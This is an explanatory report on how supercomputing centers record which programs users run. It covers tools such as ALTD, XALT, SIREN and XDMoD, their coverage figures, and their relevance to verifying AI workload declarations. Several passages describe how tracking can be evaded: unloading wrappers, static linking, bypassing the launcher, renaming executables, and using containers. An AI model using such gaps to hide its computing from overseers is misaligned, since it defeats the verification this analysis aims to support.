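# Software usage tracking at supercomputing centers as a precedent for AI workload declarations

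## Why supercomputing centers record the software their users run

Software usage tracking is the automatic recording of which programs and libraries run on a shared supercomputer, who runs them and how much computing time they take. Supercomputing centers have done this in roughly its present form since about 2010. They use the records to report to the agencies that pay for the machines, to plan purchases and to help users whose programs fail. The practice is also relevant to a newer question in AI governance: whether outsiders could check a data center operator's account of what its computers are running.

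### One job, from submission to charge

A supercomputer is usually a cluster of hundreds or thousands of machines, or nodes, that share a fast network and file storage. Many research groups use it at once. *XALT Design and Installation Manual* (Fahey, McLay and Agrawal) reports that Ranger, a machine at the Texas Advanced Computing Center (TACC), ran 2.69 million jobs in five years for 4,000 users from 359 institutions. A job is one request for computing time, and centers account for usage by job.

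Before anyone can submit a job, a project needs an allocation, which is a grant of computing time for a stated purpose. In the United States, many allocations go through ACCESS, a National Science Foundation (NSF) program that replaced XSEDE in 2022. A board reviews large requests twice a year, while smaller ones need only a short application (White, DeLeon and colleagues, 2024, *Overview of ACCESS allocated cyberinfrastructure usage*). The grant comes in service units (SUs). On most of the machines studied in *A Workload Analysis of NSF's Innovative HPC Resources Using XDMoD* (Simakov, White and colleagues, 2018), one SU was an hour on one processor core; on TACC's Stampede2 it was a node-hour, an hour on one whole computer in the cluster. A new processor does more work in an hour than an old one, so XSEDE also converted local units into XD SUs, using a scaling factor for each machine.

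Suppose a chemist holds an allocation and wants to simulate a protein with NAMD, a widely shared molecular dynamics program. On the cluster, NAMD is an executable (a program file), usually named "namd2". Someone, perhaps the chemist, a colleague or the center's staff, built that file by compiling the source code and linking it to libraries, which are ready-made code for common tasks such as passing messages between nodes. Static linking copies a library's code into the executable, while dynamic linking stores only a reference, and Linux loads the library when the program starts. Some tracking methods work only on dynamically linked programs.

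The chemist writes a job script, a short text file that lists the commands to run and the resources requested, such as four nodes for up to six hours. The chemist submits it to the scheduler, software such as Slurm that queues jobs and assigns them to machines. When four nodes are free, the scheduler starts the script. The script calls a launcher command ("aprun" on many Cray systems, "ibrun" at TACC), which starts the parallel program, namd2, on the assigned nodes. If the simulation finishes after three hours, the job has used 4 × 3 = 12 node-hours, and at one SU per node-hour the center deducts 12 SUs from the project's allocation.

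### What the scheduler's log contains

The center can work out that charge without knowing that the program was NAMD. In *IN2P3 Computing Center 2024 Workload Dataset*, Cochard and Simon (2026) published a year of job records from a French center for particle physics and astrophysics, covering nearly 45 million jobs from 945 users. Most of the fields come directly from Slurm. Each record has an anonymized user and account (the user's group); when the job was queued, started and ended; its time limit; the processors, memory and graphics chips (GPUs) it received; its peak memory and total processor time; the machines it ran on; and its final state. No field identifies the program. Slurm does keep a job name, but the user chooses it. Jakobsche, Robertsén and colleagues (2025) note in *SIREN*, a paper on a recent tracking tool, that users can easily and arbitrarily change job names and file names.

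Scheduler records omit the software a job ran because the scheduler's unit of work is the script, and one script may launch several programs in turn and spend further time preparing or moving data. In the French records, even a job's final state, "completed" or "failed", comes from the script's exit code, so careless error handling can produce the wrong label.

A scheduler log still shows how large jobs are and how long they run. *CQTwin* (2026), which presents a toolkit for analyzing such logs, includes a 2023 trace from Polaris, a supercomputer at Argonne National Laboratory. In that trace, 91% of jobs finished within an hour. Requests for eight nodes or fewer made up 69% of submissions but under 6% of the processor-hours requested, while the largest 5% of jobs accounted for 65% of those hours. On average, jobs ran for 17% of the time their users had requested. These figures would not distinguish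 a protein simulation from a neural network training run that used the same nodes for the same number of hours.

Without records of which programs ran, analysts rely on rough proxies. When Simakov and colleagues broke down NSF computing by type, they sorted jobs by machine, counting every job on three systems over the previous three years as "data intensive", whatever program it ran.

Some operating systems used to record which programs users ran. *Recent enhancements to the Automatic Library Tracking Database infrastructure* (Robinson and Stringfellow, 2013) describes how the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) lost this information. Its first Cray machine, installed in 2005, stored the complete launch command of every job, including the executable's name and arguments, so staff could easily work out how much processor time each code used. A later Cray model came with a new operating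 system that dropped the feature. In 2011 Cray restored launch commands to the system logs, but staff would have needed a complex set of scripts to search several logs on several nodes and match each command to a job and a user. They could no longer easily find out how often a given application had run in the past month.

### Who uses the records

NSF funds supercomputers that universities and research centers operate, and it wanted information about them that did not come only from the operators. In 2010 it gave the University at Buffalo a five-year award to develop, among other things, XDMoD (XD Metrics on Demand), according to Gallo, White and colleagues in *Analysis of XDMoD/SUPReMM Data Using Machine Learning Techniques*. Simakov and colleagues, who work at Buffalo, write that the tool was originally meant to give XSEDE an independent audit capability. The analysis is independent, but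 White and colleagues list scheduler logs and performance files supplied by the sites as its data sources, so the audit depends on data from the sites being audited.

Scheduler and allocation data are enough to answer many of a funder's questions. For example, Simakov and colleagues found that 4,688 of the 13,226 allocations awarded between July 2011 and the end of 2016 went unused. Most of these were small, so researchers still consumed about 89% of the total time granted. Questions about the kind of science also require a record of the executable. Simakov and colleagues relied on such records to rank the most used identified, non-proprietary applications, with NAMD first. White and colleagues relied on them to report a rapid rise in Python jobs on GPUs, which they think likely reflects AI software such as PyTorch.

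Procurement planners use software records to decide what the next machine must run well. At the National Energy Research Scientific Computing Center (NERSC) in California, which had more than 6,000 active users, staff counted how many people used each supported library on its Hopper machine between June 2012 and January 2013. Zhao reports in *Automatic Library Tracking Database at NERSC* that the center used these counts to set library priorities when buying Hopper's successor, Cori. NERSC also collected the input files of VASP, the materials-science program that used the most computing there. These files showed which VASP calculations were most common, so staff could focus on speeding up the routines behind them for the next system.

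Support staff have more routine reasons to track software. Kraken, a machine at the National Institute for Computational Sciences (NICS) in Tennessee, had more than 150 centrally installed applications and libraries, many of which worked only with a particular compiler and message-passing library. Staff had to maintain them all, and Fahey and colleagues ask whether that work is worthwhile if nobody knows how often research teams use each product. They cite an NSF task force that found no generally accepted measure of which software researchers use most. Usage records also let staff find people who still run a library with a known bug, or reconstruct how a user built a program that an upgrade later broke.

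A few of the reasons for recording software are closer to policing. Fahey and colleagues suggest that a center could spot a tampered security library by tracking changes in the shared libraries that programs load. Jakobsche and colleagues cite reports of cryptocurrency mining on supercomputers. Robinson and Stringfellow wanted to compare researchers' actual use of the Swiss systems with the declared use for which they had received allocations.

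### Why surveys and module counts fell short

Robinson and Stringfellow judged that user surveys give an incomplete picture of software use at best and a highly distorted one at worst, because surveys collect opinions about behavior and users often do not know which libraries their programs contain, let alone which versions. Their own data make this plausible. On Rosa, the center's main production machine, 116 users had run jobs without ever building a program there, compared with 470 who had built one, and people who run a colleague's executable have little reason to know what went into it.

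Counts of module loads can overstate or understate software use, although they look objective. A module is a small configuration file that makes a piece of installed software available in a user's session, and centers can log each time someone loads one. The counts overstate use because many users load a standard set of modules every time they log in and never use most of them. They understate it because other users write the file paths of centrally installed software directly into their build instructions instead of loading its module. They also miss software that users bring themselves, which has no central module.

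Robinson and Stringfellow argued this from experience and did not measure the size of either error. Twelve years later, though, Jakobsche and colleagues made much the same complaint about current systems. They added that loading one module can load others as dependencies, and that users copy job scripts from each other with the module commands still in them. The weakness seems to lie in the method, since loading a module only makes a program available, and the user may never run it.

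Standard Linux process accounting, which lists the commands that have run on a machine, is no substitute either. Fahey and colleagues say it misses applications started by another program or script, as well as libraries.

### The tracking tools and who runs them now

The first of the current line of tracking tools was the Automatic Library Tracking Database (ALTD), which Fahey, Jones and Hadri presented at a meeting of Cray users in 2010. It intercepted the linker and the launcher. NICS developed ALTD, CSCS put it into production on Rosa in March 2011, and it reached NERSC in 2012, according to Zhao. Meanwhile, TACC had its own tool, Lariat, which recorded the executable's path and the loaded modules for jobs that users started with ibrun.

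XALT merged the two. Fahey, who had been associated with ALTD for several years, led the project with Robert McLay of TACC, and they published its founding paper in 2014. The prototype ran at NICS, TACC, CSCS and Los Alamos National Laboratory. *Community Use of XALT in Its First Year in Production* (Budiardja, Fahey and colleagues, 2015) presented data from four centers and described XALT as a complement to existing logs. Early versions tracked parallel programs that use MPI, the standard method for splitting one calculation across many nodes. By 2018, when its developers held a session at the ISC supercomputing conference, version 2.0 could track other programs too. According to its current documentation, XALT also tracks Python, R and MATLAB packages, and can rank executables by node-hours, number of users or number of runs.

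XDMoD developed alongside these tools. Its SUPReMM component combines job accounting with measurements of processor, memory, network and disk use, and takes application names from Lariat or XALT where a site runs either tool. The Buffalo group released an open-source version in late 2013, and Gallo and colleagues counted well over 60 institutions using it by 2015. SIREN, from 2025, is the newest of these tools. It adds fuzzy hashes so a center can recognize a modified program. These are short fingerprints of a file that stay similar when the file changes slightly. SIREN's first trial, on the European supercomputer LUMI, involved 12 volunteers.

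Evidence of current use comes mainly from the centers' own pages. Argonne runs XALT on Polaris to track library use, according to ALCF's *XALT*, a documentation page online in June 2026. TACC's *XALT*, online in April 2026, says that TACC uses it and mentions several sites elsewhere in the world. The Ohio Supercomputer Center added XALT to the default environment of its Owens cluster in 2019, according to OSC's *xalt on owens* (2019). An ACCESS software list from March 2025 includes XALT on Purdue University's Anvil and Indiana University's Jetstream2, and ACCESS's *Xalt version 3.0.1* shows a production copy on Jetstream2 in June 2026. A catalog entry shows that a center has the tool, but not how many jobs the tool records. The best recent evidence for XDMoD is from 2024, when White and colleagues called it the main instrument for collecting and reporting ACCESS usage data, with records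 going back to January 2004.

### Workload declarations

A workload declaration is a statement by a data center's operator or host state of what its computers run, made so that others can check it. It might give only the workload type, meaning the broad kind of computing (AI training, inference with a finished model, scientific simulation), or it might list particular programs and the node-hours each used. Some proposals for international agreements on AI would rely on such declarations. Supercomputing centers already have the two kinds of information this check would compare, the purpose for which a project received its time and a record of what it ran. They also have an advantage that a treaty inspector may lack, because they control the machines and are checking their users. Under an agreement, the operator would itself be the party under suspicion. The value of the precedent therefore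 depends on how accurate this accounting has been in practice, how users have evaded it, and how much of it would still work if the operator had something to hide.

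## How a tracking tool records a job

A center can capture information about a program at four points: when someone builds it, when a job launches it, when it starts and ends, and while it runs. For the last, the center measures the machine from outside. Tracking tools combine several of these points because each misses programs that another would catch. The chemist's namd2 file can pass through all four.

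### Build time: a tag inside the executable

At the end of a build, the compiler automatically calls a program named the linker, so few users type its command, which on Linux is usually "ld". ALTD puts a wrapper in its place. The wrapper is a short script, also named "ld", that saves some information and then calls the real linker, so the build looks ordinary to the user.

The link line, the compiler's instruction to the linker ld, does not reliably show which libraries end up in the program. Robinson and Stringfellow point out that on Cray machines, modules that load by default add libraries to the link line whether or not the code needs them. ALTD therefore takes a second step to find the libraries that the linker used, according to Hadri, Fahey and colleagues in *Software Usage on Cray Systems across Three Centers (NICS, ORNL and CSCS)*. In NERSC's version, the wrapper makes the linker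 list the files it uses. The paths in this list usually contain version numbers, so the center can learn, for example, that a program contains version 3.3.0.1 of FFTW, a library for Fourier transforms.

The wrapper also links a small tag into the executable. The tag has four fields: the ALTD version, the name of the build machine, an ID and the year. Zhao gives an example from NERSC's Edison machine, with version 1.0, machine "edison", a 36-character ID and the year 2014. The tag does not name the program or its libraries. Its ID points to a row in a database table called link_tags. That row holds the username of whoever built the program, an exit code and a reference to another table, linkline, where ALTD keeps the text of the link line.

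The tag is part of the file, so it stays there when someone copies or renames the program. In Zhao's example, one NERSC user had an executable called "gvasp5.3.2" in a home directory. A lookup by tag showed that a different user had built it as "vasp" on January 3, 2013, using about 30 libraries.

Build records alone can badly misstate how much software is used. On Kraken in 2011, ATLAS was the second most linked numerical library, with 35,954 builds, but only eight users made them. Hadri and colleagues think these builds probably came from an experiment in automatic tuning, in which ATLAS repeatedly rebuilds parts of itself to find the fastest version. Such experiments can generate many executables that never do any scientific work.

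XALT kept both the linker wrapper and the tag, which its developers call a watermark. It can also record functions, the individual routines within a library. *Extending Capability and Implementing a Web Interface*, a 2016 thesis by Agrawal, describes a prototype that lists the functions a program must take from external libraries and checks them against a map of the libraries at the center. According to XALT's design documentation, the record shows only that a function is in the executable, and XALT does not check at run time whether the program ever calls it. The abstract of *Library function tracking with XALT* (2016) therefore slightly overstates what is recorded when it refers to functions "called by an application".

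All of this depends on the build going through the wrapper. Cray's own compiler used a different linker, and Kraken's staff did not have a fix until the last quarter of 2011. A program that the chemist compiled at another center would have no local tag. ALTD also misses libraries that a program loads and unloads while it runs. If NERSC's wrapper cannot create its temporary files, it links the program without tracking, so the user can still build the program but the center has no record of it.

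### Launch: one row for each run

ALTD's other wrapper runs in place of aprun, the Cray launcher. When the chemist's script calls aprun, the wrapper reads the tag in namd2 and writes a row to a table called jobs. The row contains the tag's ID, the executable's path, the username, the date, the job's ID and the build machine. The wrapper then starts the real aprun. Staff can use the tag's ID to look up the link line, and so count how often people ran programs containing a given library. In 2011 ALTD logged 1,434,972 launches by 919 users on Kraken, compared with 456,437 successful builds by 860 users. In NERSC's version, the wrapper writes a row only if it finds a tag.

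The jobs table had a date but no times, so it could not show how much computing a program had used. CSCS added an accounting table with 21 fields, which Robinson and Stringfellow describe one by one. The wrapper fills some fields just before the program starts and others just after it ends, and Slurm supplies the rest.

Suppose the chemist runs namd2 on a Cray with 32 cores per node, using a job script written when the nodes had only 24. Slurm assigns four nodes to the job from 09:00 to 12:00. The script spends ten minutes copying input files, launches namd2 at 09:10, and spends the last two minutes copying results. The main entries would be:

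| Field | Entry | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| executable | /users/chemist/bin/namd2 | the launch command |
| account_or_group | protein-sim | the account or group that ran the job |
| tag_id | 51877 | the tag inside namd2 |
| linking | static | a standard Linux command that classifies files |
| begin_time | 09:10 | a script that runs just before namd2 |
| end_time | 11:58 | a script that runs just after aprun finishes |
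| num_pes (number of processes) | 96 | the launch command |
| depth_per_pe (cores per process) | 1 | the launch command |
| used_cores | 96 | 96 × 1 |
| claimed_cores | 128 | 4 nodes × 32 cores |
| exit_code | 0 | aprun |
| app_name | (blank) | staff, who might later enter "NAMD" |

The namd2 run lasted 2.8 hours on 96 cores, or 268.8 core-hours. The scheduler's log shows that the job held 128 cores for three hours, or 384 core-hours. So namd2 accounts for 70% of the job's core-hours, and the accounting table shows that most of the rest was idle cores rather than file copying. Robinson and Stringfellow added the two core counts with this kind of waste in mind. The account field matters because one person may work on several projects, each with its own allocation.

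ALTD calculates the number of "used" cores from the launch command and does not measure activity, so a program that sat idle on 96 cores would produce the same entry. Because the user chose the file name namd2, the only evidence in this row of what the file contains is the tag, which links to the build record.

The first version of XALT also had wrappers for aprun, ibrun and other launchers, but its developers later dropped them. McLay, Fahey and Budiardja wrote in the slides for their 2017 talk, *XALT*, "Correct wrappers were a nightmare!" A launcher wrapper also records only what the launcher starts, which excludes ordinary single-process programs.

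### Start and end: code that runs inside the program

XALT 2 moved the recording into the program. The standard format for Linux executables can include a list of functions to run before the program's main routine, main(), and another list to run after it. The Linux setting LD_PRELOAD names a library to load into every dynamically linked program as it starts. If that library adds functions to the two lists, they run inside the program even if its author knew nothing about them. In an example from XALT's documentation, a program that prints "Hello World!" also prints one line before the greeting and another after it when a small library is preloaded, without any change to the program file.

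Preloading does not work on statically linked programs, a serious limitation on a machine like Rosa, where they made up 95% of jobs. XALT can track a static program only if the user built it with XALT's linker wrapper. Even then, tracking may depend on the site's settings because, according to XALT's release notes, the default changed to tracking execution by preloading alone.

Once loaded, XALT's code runs several tests before it records anything. An environment variable, a setting the program inherits from the user's session, must switch tracking on. Other variables must allow tracking of the program's type, MPI or non-MPI. The machine's name must match a pattern set by the center, which normally limits tracking to the nodes that run jobs. The executable's path must also pass the center's filter. Only one process of an MPI program, task 0, makes a record, so if a job launches different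 programs together as one MPI run, XALT records only the one running as task 0. According to the 2017 slides, XALT also lost the exit status when it dropped the launcher wrappers.

A program that passes the tests can produce a start record and an end record. XALT writes the start record only for large MPI runs. It writes the end record when main() completes, with details such as the run time, the number of tasks and the shared libraries in use. If a program crashes, it normally leaves no end record. XALT once caught the signals that Linux sends to a failing program, but this was unreliable for MPI programs, and it has been off by default since version 2.10.2.

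### What the center chooses to leave out

A tool that can record every program soon records too much data. In SIREN's trial on LUMI, 13,448 jobs started 2,317,859 processes. One volunteer accounted for 1.73 million of these, all system commands such as those for creating and deleting directories. XALT's early database had a similar problem with environment variables. By 2017, one table of them had 2.1 billion rows and took up about 200 gigabytes, while the table of program runs took up less than 5 gigabytes.

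Each center chooses which programs XALT records. XALT's *Creating a config.py file for your site* explains the rules and gives TACC's as a model. Staff write an ordered list of path patterns marked KEEP, SKIP or PKGS (for programs such as Python that load packages), and XALT uses the first pattern that matches a program's path. TACC keeps a few system commands, such as those for copying and moving files, and skips the rest. It also skips compilers, launchers and the temporary test programs that build tools generate. Staff compile the list into XALT when they install it. Since version 2.10.26, they can also filter records before they enter the database, discarding all or a percentage of those for a chosen program.

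XALT can also sample short runs. TACC's published rules set the chance of keeping a record by the program's type and run time:

| Type of program | Run time | Chance of a record |
|---|---|---|
| Non-MPI | under 30 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| Non-MPI | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 1 in 100 |
| Non-MPI | over 2 hours | certain |
| MPI, up to 127 tasks | under 15 minutes | 1 in 10,000 |
| MPI, up to 127 tasks | 15 to 30 minutes | 1 in 100 |
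| MPI, up to 127 tasks | over 30 minutes | certain |
| MPI, 128 tasks or more | any | certain |

All but the last row assume that the program finishes normally. Many long MPI programs don't, because their users let the scheduler stop them at the time limit. If the chemist ran a dynamically linked namd2 at TACC with the same 96 tasks, a 2.8-hour run that finished normally would certainly leave a record, but a run that Slurm stopped at the time limit would leave none. With 128 tasks, the interrupted run would leave a start record without an end time.

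Sampling does much less harm to totals than to individual cases. Ten thousand single-process runs of 20 minutes each, more than 3,300 hours of computing, would leave one record on average. An analyst who knows the rule can count that record 10,000 times and get a rough but unbiased estimate for runs that ended normally. The analyst cannot use it to establish whether a given user ran a given program on a given day. The rules also change. Another edition of XALT's configuration page gives limits of 15 and 30 minutes for non-MPI programs and has no sampling of MPI runs, so comparing years or centers requires the settings as well as the records.

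### Python, R and MATLAB

For a Python job, the executable is the Python interpreter, whether the user is plotting a graph or training a neural network. XALT can also record which packages a program loads in Python, R and MATLAB, using a separate hook for each. The hook writes the package names to a temporary directory while the program runs. XALT collects them when it produces the end record, so a run that crashes or falls outside the sample also loses its package list.

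Centers can filter packages by name and location. The example in XALT's documentation leaves out Python's built-in packages, packages whose names start with an underscore, and any Python package under /home, where users keep their own files. A center that copied the /home rule would record its own copy of PyTorch but not one that a researcher had installed in a home directory.

SIREN reads the list of files that Linux has mapped into the Python interpreter's memory, so it does not need a hook inside Python. Analysts later extract the package names from that list. SIREN also takes a fuzzy hash of the user's script without copying the script.

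How much SIREN collects depends on where a program is stored. For a system command, Jakobsche and colleagues record only the file's metadata (such as its size, owner and dates) and the libraries it loads. For an executable in a user's directory, they also record the loaded modules, traces left by the compiler, the memory map and three fuzzy hashes. The hashes cover the whole file, its readable text, and the names of its externally visible functions and variables. Like XALT, SIREN records only the first of a parallel job's processes. It cannot yet track programs inside containers, which package a program with its own software environment. This is because the preload setting carries over into the container but the directory with SIREN's library does not. XALT can track programs in Singularity, a common container system.

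### Outside the program: tacc_stats

A center can also measure a job without changing the program. A tool called tacc_stats does this on many NSF machines and supplies XDMoD's performance data. It reads the counters built into processors and the statistics that Linux keeps about each machine. In its usual setup, it takes readings at the start and end of a job and every ten minutes in between. The chemist's three-hour job would produce about 19 readings on each of its four nodes.

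This works without rebuilding or relinking the program, as Simakov and colleagues note, so it doesn't matter whether namd2 is statically or dynamically linked or what the chemist has named it. The readings would show how hard the chemist's 96 processes worked, which the CSCS table could not, but they do not identify the program.

Periodic readings also smooth out short events. Simakov and colleagues found no sign that applications were running short of network capacity, but they limited this finding to what the sampling intervals could show. A job shorter than ten minutes may have only start and end readings, which give totals and averages but don't show how its resource use changed over time.

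### How records travel and get lost

The original ALTD wrote a record directly to the center's database each time anyone linked or launched a program. At NERSC, which has thousands of users, this overloaded a server that other databases also depended on. Administrators also disliked making a command as basic as ld depend on a remote machine. Zhao describes a fix in which the wrappers save their data to files, and a scheduled task loads the files into the database every five minutes.

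XALT's developers also removed its direct connection to the database, which Agrawal had listed as one of three options in 2016. A center can now save records as files, send them through the system log to a central machine (described in XALT's *Load Json records via the syslog transmission style*), or post them over the network with the standard tool curl. For records saved as files, XALT's *Load Json records via file transmission style* recommends loading them at least once an hour.

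SIREN sends its records over the network by UDP, a protocol that does not wait for confirmation that a message has arrived. Jakobsche and colleagues chose it so that a fault in the tracking system would not slow or stop a user's program. SIREN sends each type of information in its own message and splits long lists across several, so a lost message may leave only a gap in the record. In the LUMI trial, about 0.02% of the 13,448 jobs, or about three, had missing fields that the researchers attributed to lost messages.

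This loss rate is very low, but it comes from 12 volunteers, not from a whole machine under load. It also counts only gaps in records that did arrive. If every message from a job disappeared, the center would notice only by comparing SIREN's database with the scheduler's log. Lost messages are still a much smaller problem than programs that a tool never detects.

### Who controls each recorder

The center has the most control over tacc_stats and the scheduler's log, which record what happens on its machines without requiring anything from the user's program.

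Whether users can turn tracking off depends on how staff install the linker and launcher wrappers. Hadri and colleagues describe two methods. The center can rename the real ld and aprun and put the wrappers in their place, as CSCS did on Rosa, so that users cannot turn tracking off. Or it can load the wrappers through a default module, as on Kraken, which any user can unload. This is partly deliberate, because it lets users bypass a wrapper that breaks their build. Oak Ridge National Laboratory used the first method on its Jaguar machine in 2009 and switched to a module when it upgraded Jaguar to Titan. Under either method, users can still bring in programs that they built elsewhere.

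Preloading gives users more control, because they can change LD_PRELOAD and XALT's on-off switch, which are environment variables, in their own sessions. SIREN's trial recorded only people who chose to load its module. Users also decide whether to link a program statically. Preloading can't record a statically linked program, but XALT can if the user built it with XALT's linker wrapper.

After capture, the center is again in control. Its staff write the filters, set the sampling rates and run the database, and users have no say in what they keep. Users control what goes into the program, what the file is called and, to a degree, the environment in which it starts.

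## How much of the computing the records cover

A center may not know what a job ran because it has no record of the executable, or because the recorded file name and path match no program on its list. XDMoD labels the first kind of job "not available" (NA) and the second "uncategorized". If the chemist's job leaves a record of namd2, XDMoD counts it as NAMD. If the chemist has renamed the file "a.out", the job is uncategorized, and if the script starts the program in a way that no tool detects, the job is NA. Coverage is the share of jobs or computing time with any record of the executable, whether or not the center recognized the program.

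Coverage also depends on whether analysts count jobs or computing time, because most jobs are small and a few large ones do most of the computing. Blue Waters, an NSF-funded Cray supercomputer in Illinois, ran about 4.5 million jobs between April 2013 and September 2016. *Final Report Workload Analysis of Blue Waters (ACI 1650758)* (Jones, White and colleagues, 2017) lists no executable for more than 287,000 of them, or about 6%, but those jobs used only about 1% of the node-hours. The difference can be larger on a GPU cluster. According to *Plenty of Room in the Middle* (Sheinberg, Gupta and Li, 2026), jobs that ended within a minute without using their GPU made up 14.1% of all jobs at Princeton in fall 2024 but only 0.02% of the reserved GPU time, so a tool could miss all of them and still cover nearly all of that time.

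### Missing records and unrecognized programs

The broadest figures cover NSF's machines from July 2011 to September 2017. Simakov and colleagues could identify the application for about 39% of the XD SUs that researchers used in those years. Another 15.6% went to executables that XDMoD had recorded but could not match to a known application. For the remaining 45% or so, XDMoD had no record of an executable, mainly because some machines did not yet support collection.

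XDMoD could therefore identify the program for 39 / (39 + 15.6), or about 71%, of the computing that had a record. Missing records affected nearly three times as much computing as unrecognized programs did. The 71% may not hold for the computing without records, because the machines that didn't collect them may have run a different mix of programs.

Stampede, a TACC machine that did collect executables, better illustrates what an instrumented system misses. In 2014 it ran 1,683,850 jobs that lasted more than a minute. Gallo and colleagues had an application name for 969,641 of them. Another 238,929 were uncategorized, with file names such as "main" or "data". The remaining 475,280 were NA, so more than a quarter of the jobs left no record even on a machine with a working tracker. If the missing jobs were mostly small, as on Blue Waters, coverage by computing time would have been higher than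 coverage by job count.

Blue Waters had by far the best coverage of the three. Jones and colleagues could name the application for more than 90% of its node-hours. They didn't recognize the executable for 7.8%, and found no executable in the records for about 1%.

| Machines and period | Unit | Named | Recorded but not recognized | No record | Named, as a share of recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
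| NSF machines, July 2011 to September 2017 | XD SUs | 39% | 15.6% | about 45% | 71% |
| Stampede, 2014 | jobs over one minute | 57.6% | 14.2% | 28.2% | 80% |
| Blue Waters, April 2013 to September 2016 | node-hours | over 90% | 7.8% | about 1% | about 92% |

Some of the names are not very informative. The NSF figures include Python as an application, although XDMoD did not capture what the interpreter was running. This is a particular problem for AI, since most AI software runs through Python. The figures also include Charm++, a programming system that NAMD and other applications use. On Blue Waters, a single category called INDUSTRY covers proprietary commercial programs.

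### Why a launcher log covered nearly everything

The Blue Waters figures come from a log of each aprun launch, which recorded the job's ID, the full command line, and the start and end times. *Challenges of Workload Analysis on Large HPC Systems* (White, Innus and colleagues, 2017) describes these logs as the main way to find out which application a job ran. The logs took up 1 gigabyte when compressed, while the full analysis used roughly 95 terabytes of data. The logging worked however the user had built the program, and the program needed no code added to it.

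Library trackers on the same machine covered much less. In 2014 and 2015, ALTD had complete data for 25% of jobs and 51% of node-hours. Including partial records raises those shares to 48% and 82%. XALT was introduced in November 2015 and had data for only 4% of node-hours up to the end of the study.

Many ALTD records were partial because the database kept only the first 4 kilobytes of each link line. Large programs have long link lines with the libraries at the end, so ALTD often cut off the part that analysts wanted. Only 0.004% of NAMD jobs had a complete link line that showed a Fourier transform library, while 85% had a shortened line that showed none. Jones and colleagues say it would be wrong to conclude from this that most NAMD jobs did not use Fourier transforms. For these jobs the center had a record of the program but not of its libraries, so anyone giving a coverage figure has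 to specify which information it covers.

Two features of Blue Waters limit how far its result applies elsewhere. Its log shows only what aprun launched, and some users launched a wrapper, such as "scheduler.x", that hid the real executable. The machine also served only about 120 to 130 projects at a time, many with very large allocations, and ten applications used about two-thirds of the node-hours. Staff could identify the software behind most of the computing from a short list of programs, which would be harder at a center with thousands of small projects.

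### Machines and jobs without records

Most of the 45% gap in the NSF figures comes from machines with no job-level data at all. When Simakov and colleagues wrote, XDMoD did not yet collect this data from Bridges in Pittsburgh, Jetstream in Indiana or Wrangler at TACC. It also lacked ordinary accounting data for Wrangler.

Some of the missing information existed elsewhere. ALTD tracked launches on Kraken, which had 112,896 cores, more than Stampede, and ran until 2014. But ALTD was not among XDMoD's sources, so XDMoD had no executable records for Kraken. Part of the gap therefore came from not combining existing records, which is easier to fix than not collecting them.

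Jetstream is a cloud system, on which users run virtual machines instead of submitting ordinary jobs. About 69% of its jobs came through a portal called Atmosphere, which reported usage only as a roughly daily total for each user and allocation. Analysts could see how many XD SUs an allocation had used, but not how many virtual machines had run, how large they were or when they ran. If an operator reported only such totals, a checker would have no records to match against individual programs.

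On machines that did have a tracker, programs went unrecorded mainly because of how users started them. Lariat missed any program started without ibrun, and TACC often told users to start programs that way. Stampede's user guide advised against using ibrun for interactive jobs, in which a person types commands on a compute node, and did not recommend it for programs that run as a single process. Lariat also malfunctioned occasionally. All of these gaps can occur without anyone intending to hide a program, but a user who wanted to hide one could also start it without ibrun.

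As a result, the records gave a distorted picture of small jobs. Over Stampede's lifetime, programs that ran as a single process, with one or more threads, made up less than 0.2% of the recorded computing. Simakov and colleagues thought the real figure was probably higher. They found that single-node jobs with an unknown launch type used about 372 million XD SUs on the three TACC machines with Lariat, and they treated this as an upper limit on how much of this work Lariat had missed.

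Between January 2016 and September 2017, most jobs with Lariat data kept their processors busy more than 90% of the time, while most jobs without it kept them busy less than 10% of the time. Simakov and colleagues attribute this largely to interactive sessions, in which the processors are idle between the user's commands. A single-process program would also show low use, since it can use only one of a Stampede node's 16 cores. Because the two groups differ, analysts cannot treat the recorded jobs as a random sample of all jobs. Low processor use would be weaker evidence of idleness on a GPU machine, where the GPUs do most of the computing.

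Measurements from outside the program fill some of these gaps. As well as reading counters, tacc_stats can list the processes running on each node, and XDMoD uses that list when Lariat and XALT have no data for a job. The 2014 Stampede figures came from Lariat alone, so this method might have identified some of the 475,280 NA jobs.

External measurement has gaps too, especially when a machine is new. For Stampede2's first five months, Simakov and colleagues had no process counts for 280 million of about 1,063 million XD SUs, or 26%. Blue Waters had no readings of memory use until March 2014, a year into the study period. From then on, Jones and colleagues had usable performance data for 94% of node-hours.

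### Statically linked programs and containers

Static linking can hide nearly all of a machine's jobs from a tracker that relies on preloading. In 2013, Robinson and Stringfellow found that statically linked programs made up 95% of jobs on Rosa and 98% on Daint, then the Swiss center's newest Cray. Rosa's figure is more reliable because it covers more than 300,000 jobs, while Daint had run only 5,873, many of them from one user. Both figures are shares of jobs, not of computing time.

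These shares were high in large part because Cray's systems had historically supported only static linking, and its compilers still used it by default in 2013. Robinson and Stringfellow add that some users may prefer static programs because they keep behaving the same way even when the machine's libraries change.

The main recording methods compare as follows:

| Recording method | Catches a statically linked program? | Catches a program started without the launcher? |
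|---|---|---|
| Launcher log or wrapper (aprun logs, ALTD, Lariat) | Yes | No |
| Preloaded library (SIREN, XALT by default) | No | Yes |
| Code added at build time (XALT's linker wrapper) | Yes, if the center's settings allow it | Yes |
| List of running processes (tacc_stats) | Yes, by name | Yes, by name |

GPU programs are less likely to be static. On Tödi, the Swiss center's GPU machine, 75% of jobs were static and 22% were dynamic, compared with 5% dynamic on Rosa. Loading CUDA, Nvidia's toolkit for programming its GPUs, automatically switched a build to dynamic linking. Python programs that use PyTorch also load most of their code as they run. Preloading should therefore cover ordinary AI jobs much better than it would have covered the jobs on Rosa, although a user can still choose to build a static program.

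Containers may be the bigger obstacle for AI work, since developers often package AI software in them. A center whose tracker cannot detect software inside containers could record most ordinary programs but a much smaller share of AI jobs.

### The people behind science gateways

A center can know which program a job ran without knowing who requested it. A science gateway is a website that lets many people run programs on a supercomputer without their own accounts. It submits all their jobs through one shared account, so the scheduler's log lists the gateway as the user. The center learns who requested a job only if the gateway attaches an identifier, usually an email address.

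Simakov and colleagues list 42 gateways, with about 2.4 million jobs among them. Adding up their figures shows that the gateways identified the person behind only about 27% of those jobs. CIPRES, the largest gateway by number of jobs, serves evolutionary biologists. It identified the person behind 507,146 of its 859,902 jobs, or 59%, between July 2011 and September 2017. I-TASSER, the second largest, did so for 4%.

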